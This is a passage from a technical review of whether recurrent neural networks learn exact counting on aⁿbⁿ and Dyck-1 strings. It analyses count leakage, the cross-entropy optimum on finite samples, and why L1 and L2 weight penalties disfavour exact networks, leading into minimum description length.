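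Uⁿ(1 − Uⁿ)/(1 − U) − (1 − Uⁿ)/(1 − U) = −(1 − Uⁿ)²/(1 − U) ≈ −n²δ

where the approximation holds as long as nδ is small. The square has a simple origin. At every step the cell loses the fraction δ of whatever it holds. Plotted against time, the count is a triangle of height n and base 2n, with an area of n², so the losses add up to n²δ.

The table below shows how the cell behaves with δ = 0.001. The last column is for a cell with the same U in which each a adds 1.02 instead of 1.

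| n | Held after the a's | Left over after the b's | Left over if each a adds 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.99 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| 10 | 9.96 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20 | 19.81 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 39.23 | −1.54 | −0.79 |
| 100 | 95.21 | −9.06 | −7.34 |

Whether a leftover matters depends on the output layer's threshold between "finished" and "one b to go". If the threshold is halfway, at 0.5, the cell is right as long as the leftover is smaller than half a unit. In the cell with equal steps, the leftover exceeds half a unit from n = 23 onward, and the cell predicts the end too early. It makes no mistakes on strings up to n = 20.

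In general, the reach is about √(0.5/δ), so doubling it requires a weight four times as precise. A reach of 100 needs δ = 0.00005, and a reach of 1,000 needs δ = 0.0000005. In an LSTM, each doubling of the reach requires the forget gate's input to grow by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which reduces the sigmoid's slope to a quarter of its previous value.

The last column shows how two errors can offset each other. If each a adds 1 + ε, the leftover is roughly nε − n²δ, and the two terms cancel at n = ε/δ, which is 20 here. On strings up to that length, this cell is off by at most about 0.1, compared with 0.39 for the cell with equal steps, even though it violates both conditions for exact counting and the other cell violates only one. Training on those strings could settle on such a pair of weights, but on longer strings the squared term dominates.

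The LSTM that fails at n = 73 seems to leak in this way, or worse. If the error in its count grew in proportion to n and first caused a mistake at n = 73, accuracy up to n = 1,500 would still be about 99%. If the error grew in proportion to n², accuracy would be between 81% and 91%, depending on the output layer's threshold. Both estimates assume that a network that predicts the end too early keeps predicting it for the rest of the b's. The measured accuracy is lower, at 77.3%, so either the count drifts even faster or something else also fails on very long strings.

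### Early or late

A forget gate cannot exceed 1, so an imperfect one always pulls the count towards 0, which it then reaches too early. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM made the opposite error and accepted one b too many, so it must have counted up in larger steps than it counted down. Weiss and colleagues attribute the drift to gates that are not fully saturated, and give the example of steps of 0.99 up and 0.98 down. Unequal steps produce an error proportional to n rather than n².

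Gers and colleagues found the opposite in their networks, which generally counted up in slightly smaller steps than they counted down. The count can then mark the end of the string. If each a adds 1 − ε and each b subtracts 1, the count is still positive after n − 1 b's and below 0 after the nth, as long as nε is less than 1. With ε = 0.01, this works up to n = 99.

El-Naggar and colleagues (2022) built strings to help distinguish a decaying count from unequal steps. Each string repeats a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing ones until it has 2,000 brackets, with j between 10 and 1,000. A decaying count loses about j²δ in each block, or 1,000jδ over the whole string, so the error grows with j. Unequal steps produce the same total error whatever j is. The LSTMs and GRUs did better on small j, as expected if their counts decayed. The position at which the ReLU networks failed did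 not depend on j.

For j = 500, the first half of the string is aⁿbⁿ with n = 500. Most of the LSTMs failed shortly before position 1,000, so they too predicted the end early. Most of the ReLU networks failed at position 1,000 because they subtracted too little for each closing bracket, which left the count above 0. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing bracket.

El-Naggar and colleagues also asked whether more training would remove the error. They took 60 LSTMs from different stages of training and compared each one's validation loss with the position of its first failure on strings of 1,000 brackets. The logarithm of the loss accounted for about half of the variation in that position (R² = 0.51), but for less than a tenth in the ReLU networks. LSTMs with a lower loss therefore tended to fail later in the string, but the loss falls more and more slowly during training, and training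 some of the networks for 100 rounds instead of 30 brought no further benefit. On a quick inspection, they found only a few networks with any saturated gates. They suggest that their best network was a ReLU because ReLU cells don't need saturation. However, ReLU networks did worse on average, and many of the 30 they trained never learned the task.

### Linear cells trained on short strings

In an LSTM it is hard to say which weight is responsible for an error. The single linear cell has only a few weights, and one can check them directly against the two conditions for exact counting, α/β = −1 and U = 1. In their 2023 paper on these cells, El-Naggar and colleagues trained them on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets in any order, with ten runs for each length, and then read off α/β and U. One version of the task had two classes, more opening than closing brackets or not. The other had three, with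 balanced strings in a class of their own. For cells without a bias, the average accuracies were:

| Training length | Two classes, 20 brackets | Two classes, 50 brackets | Three classes, 20 brackets | Three classes, 50 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

All the cells trained on strings of 4 or 8 brackets classified every training string correctly. Their weights came closer to meeting the two conditions as the training strings got longer, but did not meet them. Adding a trainable bias did not change this pattern. In the three-class task, a few cells trained on 8 brackets classified every 50-bracket string correctly, which again shows only that their errors were too small to matter at that length.

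The training strings allow a range of ratios between the closing step and the opening step. In the two-class task with U = 1 and strings of even length L, a balanced string must not end above 0, so the closing step must be at least as large as the opening one. The hardest string in the other class has two more opening brackets than closing ones and must end above 0, so the closing step must be less than (L + 2)/(L − 2) times the opening one. This upper limit is 3 for L = 4, 1.67 for L = 8 and 1.08 for L = 50, and for L = 2 there is none. Every ratio in the range gives perfect training accuracy, but only a ratio of 1 counts exactly.

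The trained cells miss the exact solution in the direction this calculation predicts. In the two-class task, the average α/β was above −1, so the closing steps were too large, and it moved towards −1 with longer training strings. The average was not above −1 in the three-class task, where balanced strings have their own class. The two-class task also directly penalises the exact cell, which holds 0 after every balanced string. Without a bias, the output neuron turns 0 into a probability of one half, so a cell with a slightly too large closing step has a lower loss on those strings.

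## What cross-entropy on a finite sample rewards

### The argument in four steps

Lan and colleagues argue that a wider search over settings, more training steps or more data would not cure the failures on aⁿbⁿ. Their argument has four steps:

1. The architecture can express the exact solution.
2. Training moves the weights towards lower values of the objective.
3. Some inexact networks have a value as low as the exact solution's, or lower.
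4. So a stronger optimiser would not help.

The hand-built LSTM establishes step 1 for its architecture. Step 2 concerns the search, so only experiments with optimisers and starting points can test it. Step 3 can be tested without training, by evaluating the objective at an exact network and at an inexact one. A failure at n = 73 does not by itself support any of these steps, since a weak optimiser would also produce it.

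If some inexact network has a strictly lower training objective than the exact solution, a perfect optimiser will always miss the exact solution. If the two tie for the lowest value, a perfect optimiser could return either, and something other than the objective determines which.

All exact solutions give the same probabilities at every step, so under plain cross-entropy they have the same loss, however much their weights differ. Comparing an inexact network with one exact solution is therefore enough to show whether it has a lower loss than all of them. This no longer holds once the objective includes a weight penalty.

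### Fitting the sample's accidents

Over the whole distribution, no network can do better than the exact solution's 2.94 bits per string. On a sample, a network does best by matching the frequencies that happen to occur there. Suppose N strings contain K a's in total, and a network counts perfectly but gives probability q to going on at each decision. It pays

K × log₂(1/q) + N × log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits,

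which is lowest at q = K/(K + N). This equals the true value of 0.7 only if K is exactly 7N/3. For N = 950, the size of the training set behind the LSTM that fails at n = 73, K would have to be 2,216.67. The exact solution therefore cannot have the lowest loss on any sample of that size, whatever strings it contains.

In a large sample, fitting one probability freely lowers the total cross-entropy by only half a nat (0.72 bits) on average, out of about 2,800 bits for the 950 strings. A network can lower it further by learning a separate stopping probability after each number of a's. About 16 values of n, from 0 to 15, have an expected count of at least one, so this would save roughly 12 bits, or 0.0015 per prediction in the units that Lan and colleagues use.

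The losses Lan and colleagues report differ by about that much. The lowest training loss they found was 0.358 both near the hand-built network and near the LSTM that fails at n = 73, and 0.357 near the best network trained without a penalty, dropout or early stopping. The best deterministic accuracy was 65.0% near the network trained without these measures and 77.3% near the one that stopped early. Lan and colleagues call it trivial that minimising cross-entropy alone leads to overfitting, and they are clearly right about the loss. It is less clear from one pair of networks that overfitting also damages the count.

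In a more direct test, Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent at an exact network for aⁿbⁿ. This time it was a "free-form" recurrent network, whose units can connect in any pattern and use different activation functions. After 1,000 rounds without a penalty, the training loss had fallen from 1,532.33 to 1,529.48 bits, while the gap between the test loss and the optimum had grown from 0.1% to 0.2%. They describe this as drifting away from the exact solution.

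Their figures are also consistent with a milder interpretation, in which the trained network kept counting correctly and changed little more than its stopping probability. The optimal loss on their sample of 500 strings was 1,531.77 bits, which implies that the strings contained 1,789 a's. The a's therefore ended at 27.9% of the points where they could have, compared with the grammar's probability of 30%. A network that counted perfectly and used 0.279 as its stopping probability would have a loss of 1,529.15 bits on this sample and a test loss 0.17% above the optimum. Both numbers are close to those of the trained network, although the losses alone cannot confirm this interpretation.

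An evolutionary search, which changes networks at random and keeps the better ones, lowered the training loss further. When Abudy and colleagues let it change only the weights, it reached 1,524.71 bits, again with a test loss 0.2% above the optimum. When it could also add units and connections, with the description length capped at three times that of the exact network, it reached 1,488.17 bits. This is 2.8% below the optimum for the sample, but the test loss was 13% above the test optimum. The 13% depends on replacing zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁰. Without that replacement the test loss is infinite, because the network gave probability 0 to symbols that occur in the test set. The wider search under plain cross-entropy found a much worse network, and the freedom to add units and connections seems to have mattered.

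### How little long strings weigh

In a larger sample from the same grammar, chance deviations from the true probabilities are smaller, and over the full distribution they vanish. In exact arithmetic, a network then reaches the lowest loss only if it gives the true probabilities after every possible prefix. Step 3 is therefore false for this ideal loss, although the exact solution's advantage is extremely small.

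The probability that n is 73 or more is 0.7⁷³ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻¹². If a network's loss is k bits higher on each such string, its average loss rises by only 4.9 × 10⁻¹² × k bits. Near a loss of 2.94 bits, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, and rounding removes any change smaller than half of that, so the failure would have to add more than 24,000 bits per string to change the computed loss. At n = 73 the trained LSTM gives the wrong symbol a higher probability than the right one at one step, which adds at least 1 bit and probably not many more. Even at 10 extra bits per string, a failure that begins at n = 52 or later would not change the computed loss.

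This calculation does not quite settle what gradient descent would do with the full distribution, because gradient descent follows gradients and does not compare rounded losses. A string with a tiny weight still contributes a gradient in the right direction. But a program adds that gradient to those of all the other strings, and rounding removes it from the sum too unless the others almost cancel out.

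A real sample almost certainly contains none of the long strings. A string with n of 73 or more is expected about once in 200 billion draws. The largest training sets in Lan and colleagues' search had just under 10,000 strings, so each had about a 1 in 20 million chance of containing one.

### Not an optimum, or one of many

The exact solution combines a set of probabilities with a count. It sets the probability of another a to 0.7, but some other value almost always gives a slightly lower plain cross-entropy on the training sample. Counting correctly beyond the training lengths does not lower the loss at all. If no training string has n above 21, a network that goes wrong at n = 22 has the same loss as one that behaves identically up to 21 and never goes wrong.

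*Position* (2024) makes a similar point about the full distribution. It considers a language model whose distribution matches the true one for aⁿbⁿ exactly. Some prompts, such as those beginning with b, have probability 0, so the true distribution does not define how they continue, and the loss is the same whatever probabilities the model assigns to their continuations. A perfect fit therefore does not determine whether the model would still balance the a's and b's after a prompt that breaks the rule about their order. This does not matter for an exact solution as defined here, which has to be right only on strings of the language. On a finite sample, however, the loss is also unaffected by how the model continues prefixes found only in strings longer than those in the sample, and an exact solution has to be right on those strings too.

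*On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* reports that ten LSTMs trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, identical except for their initial weights, converged to similar losses, but each first failed at a different length.

A tie supports a weaker version of step 4. Lowering the loss further gives no reason to expect an exact count, but it does not lead away from one. With enough capacity, a network could both fit the sample's frequencies and count perfectly. The LSTM in Lan and colleagues' experiments has only three memory components. If learning the frequencies takes up components that the counter needs, the sample loss would favour a worse count. The network with the lower loss and 65.0% accuracy is consistent with this possibility, but also with several others.

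### Where the minima lie for a ReLU cell

In a 2023 study, El-Naggar and colleagues directly mapped the loss around the exact solution for a single ReLU cell. The cell reads a Dyck-1 string, and after each bracket two sigmoid outputs indicate which brackets could come next. An opening bracket is always possible, so the first target is always 1. The second target, for a closing bracket, is 0 if the string so far is balanced and 1 otherwise.

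El-Naggar and colleagues varied the recurrent weight U from 0.9995 to 1.0005 and the opening step from 0.98 to 1.02, using eleven values for each, and computed the loss on 5,000 strings of up to 50 brackets. On strings of 1,000 brackets, networks failed later the closer their weights were to the exact counting conditions, but neither cross-entropy nor squared error was lowest at those conditions. The result was the same with closing steps between 0.5 and 2. El-Naggar and colleagues proved the counting conditions but located the minima numerically, on a grid, although Lan and colleagues describe the finding about the minima as analytical.

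The output layer helps explain the mismatch. In the exact network, the second output has a bias of −0.5. If its weight from the cell is 1, the output is σ(−0.5) = 0.38 at a count of 0, where the target is 0, and σ(0.5) = 0.62 at a count of 1, where the target is 1. Both are on the right side of the 0.5 threshold but far from their targets. Raising the cell's value therefore lowers the loss wherever brackets are still open and raises it wherever the string is balanced. Only about 5% of positions are balanced, and the two effects need not cancel at the weights that count correctly.

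With a sharper output layer, such as one with a weight of 20 and a bias of −10, the exact cell's outputs would be within 0.00005 of their targets, and its loss would be almost 0. The lowest possible loss is 0, because the string so far fully determines the targets. If the output weights are free to grow, an inexact cell can also get arbitrarily close to 0, provided that it stays on the right side of the threshold on all strings of up to 50 brackets. The exact cell is then tied with many others again. So the grid shows that the exact cell is not an optimum for the output layer used in the grid.

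El-Naggar and colleagues also trained networks that started from the exact weights. After 30 rounds with cross-entropy, all ten networks still classified every training string correctly, but on strings of 1,000 brackets they got only 2.9% right on average, where the exact network gets 100%. With squared error the figure was 1.2%. These runs are weaker evidence about the loss than the grid, because they used Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each step, with a learning rate of 0.01, so early steps change each weight by about 0.01. A change of that size in U would spoil the count on long strings even if the minimum had been at the exact weights.

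### Whether the data are at fault

Perhaps cross-entropy only looks bad because the strings are too short, too unevenly distributed or all correct. Researchers have varied each of these.

*On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* compared drawing n between 1 and 50 from a uniform distribution with drawing it from distributions that favored both extremes, short strings or long strings. Uniform sampling gave the best results on average. Networks trained on wider ranges of n first failed at larger n, and those trained only on n from 50 to 100 also handled shorter strings. But an LSTM with 36 hidden units, far more than aⁿbⁿ needs, still failed at n = 1,000, where it predicted the end of the string three symbols too early.

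This study also used a different training signal. At each step the target was the set of all permitted next symbols, and the loss was squared error. During the a's, both a and b are always permitted, so the targets contain no accidental frequencies to fit. The networks still failed on long strings, so fitting accidental frequencies cannot be the whole explanation, and the cause must be the ties, the search or both.

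The change of signal also matters when lengths are uniform. If n is uniform between 1 and 50 and a network learns to predict the next symbol, the correct probability that the a's stop after the kth is 1/(51 − k). This is 1/50 after the first a, one half after the 49th and 1 after the 50th. A network therefore gets the lowest loss by learning that no string has more than 50 a's, which works against generalising to longer strings. Targets that list the permitted symbols avoid this problem.

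Training on incorrect strings can help distinguish solutions that behave the same on correct ones. As El-Naggar and colleagues observed in 2022, the true count never goes below 0 in valid Dyck-1 strings, so a ReLU cell should behave like a linear one on them. The 2023 study therefore also trained ReLU cells on strings with surplus closing brackets, in which 65% of the positions have a count of 0. These networks mostly did better on ordinary Dyck-1 strings than those trained on Dyck-1 itself. One that started from the exact weights still got every string of 1,000 brackets right. However, only 6 of 41 runs from random starting weights converged, compared with 18 of 45 on Dyck-1.

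*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad et al., 2024) varied the training signal more systematically. Its networks learned to accept or reject strings from 10,000 labelled examples of up to 40 symbols. Half of the proposed negative examples were random strings, and the other half were correct strings with a few random edits, which are much harder to tell from correct ones. The networks were trained on the label loss alone, or with an added next-symbol loss, a loss on the set of permitted next symbols, or both. No combination was consistently best across 18 languages and three architectures. The label loss alone was best most often, and combinations that included the next-symbol loss were best least often.

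Their languages do not include aⁿbⁿ. The closest is Majority, the set of binary strings with more 1s than 0s, which a single counter can recognise. On strings of up to 500 symbols, LSTMs averaged 95% with the best of the four losses. When the validation set included strings of up to 80 symbols, the best of 40 LSTMs reached 100%. But Majority depends only on which symbol is more frequent, so a slightly wrong count can change the answer only when the two numbers are nearly equal. On tasks closer to aⁿbⁿ, neither the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on labelled strings nor the linear cells of El-Naggar and colleagues learned to count exactly.

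### When new data amount to a new objective

Changing the training sample and changing the loss or penalty are different enough remedies to judge separately. Strictly speaking, both change the objective, because the objective is the loss on the training sample plus any penalty. By that definition, there would be no real dispute over whether the data or the objective is at fault.

Drawing more strings from the same grammar leaves the expected loss as it was. The accidental frequencies fade, but the longest string hardly grows. This is the purest case of blaming the data, and here the 0.7⁷³ calculation supports Lan and colleagues. No realistic amount of extra data would bring in the strings on which the network fails. Their own search included training sets ten times as large, and the selected network did not come from one of them. (That comparison is imperfect, because the validation strings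 began wherever the training strings ended, and so differed between sets.)

Drawing longer or more evenly distributed strings changes the expected loss, and with next-symbol prediction it also changes which predicted probabilities minimize that loss. These changes help, so the claim that more data would not overcome the failures is too strong if it covers every kind of data. But the networks still fail, only at a different point. When a counter is read through a threshold, for any finite set of strings there are some inexact networks that handle every string in the set correctly.

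Replacing the loss function with a new training signal can, in principle, remove the tie. Suppose a linear cell is trained to output the count itself, with squared error on its value. The string `(` then requires an opening step of 1, `((` requires U = 1, and `)` requires a closing step of −1. These three strings are enough to make the exact cell the only minimum. The problem therefore comes from both the finite sample and a loss that tolerates small errors in the count. But training on the count gives the network the quantity it was supposed to discover. If the network sees only the strings, the objective needs another term to choose among networks that fit them equally well.

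## Whether L1 and L2 penalties favour the exact network

When many networks fit the training strings equally well, the usual way to choose among them is to add a penalty on the size of the weights:

objective = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. The coefficient λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The idea is that a network with small weights is simple, and a simple network is more likely to have found the rule than to have memorised the sample.

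### Size and information

Reducing a weight from 15 to 14 lowers the L1 penalty by λ and the L2 penalty by 29λ, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers either penalty by λ. L1 therefore pushes small weights toward 0 as strongly as large ones and sets many of the small weights to exactly 0, which removes those connections. L2 mostly shrinks the large weights and rarely brings any to 0.

Neither penalty measures how much information a weight holds. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives the extreme case of a network that memorises *War and Peace* by storing the text as the binary digits of a single weight between 0 and 1. The penalty on that weight is below λ, however long the book is. Real weights have limited precision, but as Abudy points out, a large network can spread the text over many of them. At eight bits a character,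 750,000 weights of 32 bits each could hold a book of three million characters.

Lan and colleagues use an older example, in which one number stores a stack of binary digits. The i-th digit from the top, wᵢ, contributes (2wᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859, and the number stays below 1 however deep the stack is. The L1 and L2 penalties are therefore larger for a weight of 1 than for a weight that encodes a hundred digits. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never reach such a weight, but a better optimiser might.

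Up to a constant, the L2 penalty is the number of bits needed to write down the weights in a code designed for a Gaussian distribution around 0, provided that every weight has the same precision. Because of this assumption, the penalty ignores the difference in precision between 0.5 and 0.4837. The University of Toronto's *Minimum description length (mdl) based training of a multilayer perceptron* describes a program that drops the assumption by treating each weight as noisy and taking into account the variance of the noise as well as the mean.

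For aⁿbⁿ, L1 and L2 penalties work against an exact LSTM more directly. The LSTM needs large weights to saturate its forget gate and keep its count exact, and the penalties increase with the size of those weights. This is true whether or not any other network stores information in small weights.

### Scores around the exact and the trained network

Lan and colleagues tested the penalties by computing the objective for known networks, without training new ones. An LSTM of this size has about a hundred weights, too many for an exhaustive search, so they examined two-dimensional slices of the weight space. For a given network, they drew two random directions and scaled them neuron by neuron to match the size of the network's own weights. They then computed the objective on a 51-by-51 grid, adding between −1 and 1 times each direction to the network's weights.

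They did this around the hand-built LSTM, the trained LSTM that fails at n = 73, and the best LSTM trained without early stopping. The table gives the lowest objective value on each slice and the deterministic accuracy of the network at that point on all strings up to n = 1,500.

| Penalty | λ | Hand-built | Accuracy | Trained | Accuracy | Trained, no early stopping | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
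| None | – | 0.358 | 100% | 0.358 | 77.33% | 0.357 | 64.97% |
| L1 | 0.1 | 250 | 100% | 16.7 | 77.21% | 18.5 | 86.73% |
| L1 | 0.5 | 1,240 | 96.23% | 81.7 | 77.21% | 89.4 | 96.24% |
| L1 | 1.0 | 2,480 | 0.00% | 163 | 0.13% | 178 | 96.24% |
| L2 | 0.1 | 37,200 | 99.87% | 42.3 | 77.21% | 58.0 | 90.34% |
| L2 | 0.5 | 186,000 | 99.87% | 210 | 70.38% | 285 | 91.81% |
| L2 | 1.0 | 372,000 | 99.87% | 420 | 70.38% | 569 | 91.81% |

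Without a penalty, the hand-built network and the trained one both have a loss of about 0.358. Their cross-entropies differ by less than 0.001, so even a very small penalty coefficient λ gives the network with smaller weights the lower total loss. The L1 penalty is about 2,500 for the hand-built network and about 163 for the trained one, so under L1 the trained network, which miscounts, has the lower loss whenever λ is above roughly 0.0000004.

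A network can score high accuracy on the hand-built network's slice without counting correctly. One that always predicts b and never the end of the string would score exactly the 99.87% in the L2 rows, so the networks with the lowest L2 objective have very probably lost their count altogether. The 96.23% corresponds to an average of about 28 wrong steps per string, which may also mean that no string is entirely right. The trained network's 0.13% under L1 is what a network would score if it predicted the end after every b, since it would be right only at the last step of each string.

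The row for L1 with λ = 0.1 is less damaging to the penalties, because the lowest point on the hand-built network's slice still has 100% accuracy. That point is a neighbour of the hand-built network with slightly smaller weights and, as far as the test shows, the same behaviour. It scores 250, while the hand-built network itself would score about 251.

### Coefficients too large for any network

Lan and colleagues average the cross-entropy over all prediction steps, which keeps it below 1, but sum the penalty over all the weights. With λ = 0.1, the smallest coefficient they tried, the trained network's L1 objective is 16.7. The cross-entropy contributes about 0.36 of that, so the penalty makes up 98% of the objective.

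A network whose weights are all 0 gives each of the three symbols probability 1/3 at every step, so its cross-entropy is ln 3 = 1.10 and its penalty is 0. Its objective of 1.10 is lower than every penalised score in the table, so with these coefficients a network that has learned nothing scores better than both the trained network and the exact one.

From the same figures one can work out how small λ must be for a network to score better than the one with no weights. The gain in cross-entropy is 1.10 − 0.36 = 0.74, and λ times the penalty has to stay below that:

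| Network | Penalty | Size of the penalty | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | L1 | about 163 | 0.0045 |
| Hand-built | L1 | 2,508 | 0.0003 |
| Trained | L2 | about 420 | 0.0018 |
| Hand-built | L2 | 404,329 | 0.0000018 |

The coefficients that Lan and colleagues tried, 0.1 to 1, are all at least 20 times too large. This also weakens their search over training settings, because 2,880 of its 3,360 configurations used an L1 or L2 penalty with one of these coefficients. If training used the objective as they define it, those runs had little chance of learning to count, and the selected network unsurprisingly came from the 480 runs without a penalty. The search provides almost no evidence about the milder penalties that a practitioner would use.

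Their description-length score replaces the penalty with the number of bits needed to encode the network. The hand-built network scores 3,920, of which its weights account for less than 1,500 bits under their encoding rules. An average cross-entropy of 0.358 is too small to account for the rest, so the score must sum the cross-entropy over the whole sample. The sample contains about 5,400 predictions, so a penalty coefficient of 0.1 with an averaged loss is equivalent to one of about 540 with a summed loss, whereas the description-length score uses a coefficient of 1.

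The comparison between the penalties and description length is therefore uneven, because the data account for most of the description-length score and almost none of the L1 and L2 scores. Summing the cross-entropy and setting λ to 1 puts L1 on the same scale as description length. The exact, hand-built network then scores about 1,930 + 2,508 = 4,440, the trained one about 1,930 + 163 = 2,090, and the network with no weights about 5,910. This change removes the absurd minima, and the exact network now beats the empty one, but it still scores much worse than the trained one.

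### Whether the constant 127 decides the result

The constant 127 is far larger than saturation needs, so a defender of the penalties could say that the exact network lost the comparison only because Lan and colleagues built it with such a large constant.

To check this, replace 127 by a general constant K. The proposed change g has four weights of size K, the input and forget gates have six biases of size K, and the output gate has three weights of size 2K and three biases of size K. Together they contribute

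4K + 6K + 6K + 3K = 19K to L1, and

4K² + 6K² + 12K² + 3K² = 25K² to L2.

The output layer, which does not depend on K, adds about 95 to L1 and 1,104 to L2. With K = 20, the input gate, the forget gate and the tanh still round to their limits in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network counts just as well.

| Network | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, K = 127 | 2,508 | 404,329 |
| Hand-built, K = 20 | 475 | 11,104 |
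| Trained (lowest on its slice) | about 163 | about 420 |

Reducing K shrinks the gap from a factor of about 960 to 26 under L2, and from 15 to 3 under L1, but the exact network still has the larger penalty. For the two networks to tie under L1, K would have to fall to about 3.6, where the forget gate keeps only 97% of the count at each step. Under L2 no value of K is small enough, because the exact network's output layer alone has a larger penalty than the whole trained network.

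This result may not hold for exact networks in general, because nobody designed this one to have small weights. Its output layer, for instance, lowers the probability of impossible symbols to 0.00006, and a less strict one would have smaller penalties. The unavoidable part of the penalty comes from the counting cell, whose forget gate needs an input of about 17.3. A single bias can supply that, adding 17.3 to the L1 penalty and 299 to the L2 penalty, both below the trained network's totals. An exact counter with smaller penalties than the trained network may therefore exist. Lan and colleagues similarly say that better optima with perfect performance could lie elsewhere under L1 and L2, though they think it unlikely.

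### Why the penalty pulls a saturated gate open to leaks

Even if such a counter exists, it would not minimise the penalised objective. In the hand-built network, lowering K from 127 to 126 reduces both penalties without changing any predictions, so the hand-built network is not a minimum of either objective. So far this is harmless, because the new network is equally exact. K can be lowered further in the same way until the gates are only just saturated.

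Below that point the network starts to leak, and the leak will grow unless the gradient of the loss is strong enough to counter the penalty. With a forget-gate input of x, the error in the count at the end of a string is, as before, about n²e⁻ˣ. The average of n² under the grammar is 13.2, so at x = 17.3 the count at the end of a training string is wrong by about 0.0000004 on average.

Suppose, generously, that the loss on a string rises by 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for every unit of error in the count. Spread over the 5.67 predictions in an average string, the loss then resists a further reduction of x with a slope of

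10 × 13.2/5.67 × e⁻¹⁷·³ ≈ 0.0000007.

The L1 penalty pulls the gate's bias down with a slope of λ, and the L2 penalty with a slope of 2λ times the bias. Unless λ is below about one in a million, the penalty outweighs the opposing gradient from the training data, and the gate leaves saturation. Long strings would produce a stronger opposing gradient, but the sample does not contain them.

This reasoning applies to any LSTM that keeps its count in a memory cell whose forget gate is saturated, whatever its other weights are. It is stronger evidence against the penalties than the slices are, because the slices can easily miss the direction that shrinks all the gate weights together. In a space of about a hundred dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to that one. Neighbouring points on the grid around the hand-built network are also 0.04 of the network's size apart, so a single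 step can change a gate weight by several units.

Networks that count without saturation have a related problem. Over the full distribution, an exact solution has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so the slope of the loss is 0 there if the loss is smooth. The slope of the penalty is not 0 for any nonzero weight, so the sum of the two has its minimum elsewhere, although that minimum gets closer to the exact solution as λ shrinks. A ReLU cell could be an exception, because its value has a corner at 0, exactly where a correct count ends, and a corner can hold a weight in place against a small penalty.

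### Gradient descent from exact weights

If the slope argument is right, penalised training that starts from an exact solution will move away from it. An experiment by Abudy and colleagues tests this. It includes the unpenalised run on aⁿbⁿ that started from an exact free-form network. Abudy reports that the experiment also covered L1 and L2 penalties, both with λ = 1, and two more languages, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1. Every starting network used only activation functions that gradient descent can handle, and training ran for 1,000 rounds with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001.

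In the table, training loss is the total in bits, test loss is in bits per string, and the gaps show how far each loss is above or below the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Penalty | Training loss | Test loss | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | (start) | 1,532.33 | 2.94 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | None | 1,529.48 | 2.94 | −0.1% | 0.2% |
| | L1 | 1,543.98 | 2.95 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
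| | L2 | 1,531.69 | 2.95 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | (start) | 1,484.15 | 2.94 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | None | 1,482.91 | 2.94 | −0.1% | 0.1% |
| | L1 | 1,491.15 | 2.96 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| | L2 | 1,487.84 | 3.00 | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | (start) | 1,544.28 | 1.78 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| | None | 1,544.03 | 1.78 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| | L1 | 1,561.23 | 1.86 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| | L2 | 1,562.96 | 1.84 | 1.2% | 4.4% |

The test gap grew in all nine runs, and in every language it grew more with a penalty than without one. On aⁿbⁿ the changes are small: the worst run is only about 0.015 bits per string above the optimum. On Dyck-1 the penalties did more damage, taking the gap from 0.8% to between 4% and 5%. (A starting gap of 0.8% also means that the Dyck-1 network was only nearly exact to begin with.)

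In five of the six penalised runs, the training loss ended higher than it started, so these networks fit the sample less well than the exact solution did. Abudy takes the results as evidence that the standard penalties do not prevent overfitting, but by Abudy's key to the results, a loss above the optimum is a sign of underfitting. The penalty made the weights smaller and the predictions on the training strings less accurate, as one would expect from the slopes. The starting networks for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ use weights of 15 and more, and large output weights keep the probability of impossible symbols close to 0.

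The distance the networks moved is weak evidence of where the minimum lies. At this learning rate, if every round was a single step over the whole sample, no weight can have moved by much more than 0.1, and longer training might have taken the networks much further. A change of that size is slight for a weight of 15, but it would ruin the count if made to the recurrent weight of 1 that keeps it. A linear cell with U = 0.9 that counts up and down in equal steps is already wrong by more than half a unit at n = 3.

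The test losses don't show whether the penalised networks still count correctly on long strings. The aⁿbⁿ test set runs to 1,000 beyond the longest training string, but the loss weights each string by its true probability, so strings with n above 20 make up 0.08% of the total weight. The Dyck-1 test set contains only strings of up to 10 brackets, so the larger gaps there reflect worse probabilities on short strings, which one would expect to be easier. El-Naggar and colleagues tested long strings after training from exact weights and found that the networks lost count, but their networks had no weight penalty.

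Abudy used one random seed for training and one for the sample, so the exact sizes of the gaps may be partly due to chance. He concludes that exact solutions "are not even local minima" of the penalised objectives. For networks with a saturated gate, the slopes show this for all but very small coefficients. For his free-form networks, the evidence is six short runs, all with the same coefficient, and weaker penalties would leave the minimum closer to the exact weights. In a counter, however, being closer to the exact weights only delays the first error, since a recurrent weight of 0.9999 still miscounts from about n = 71.

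## Description length as the training objective

An objective can penalise the information in the weights instead of their size. Suppose a sender transmits a network to a receiver, and then transmits the training strings in a code that relies on the network's predictions. The network takes |H| bits and the encoded strings take |D:H| bits. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle (1978) selects the network with the smallest total, |H| + |D:H|. A network that memorises the strings reduces |D:H| but increases |H|.

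### A common unit for data and weights

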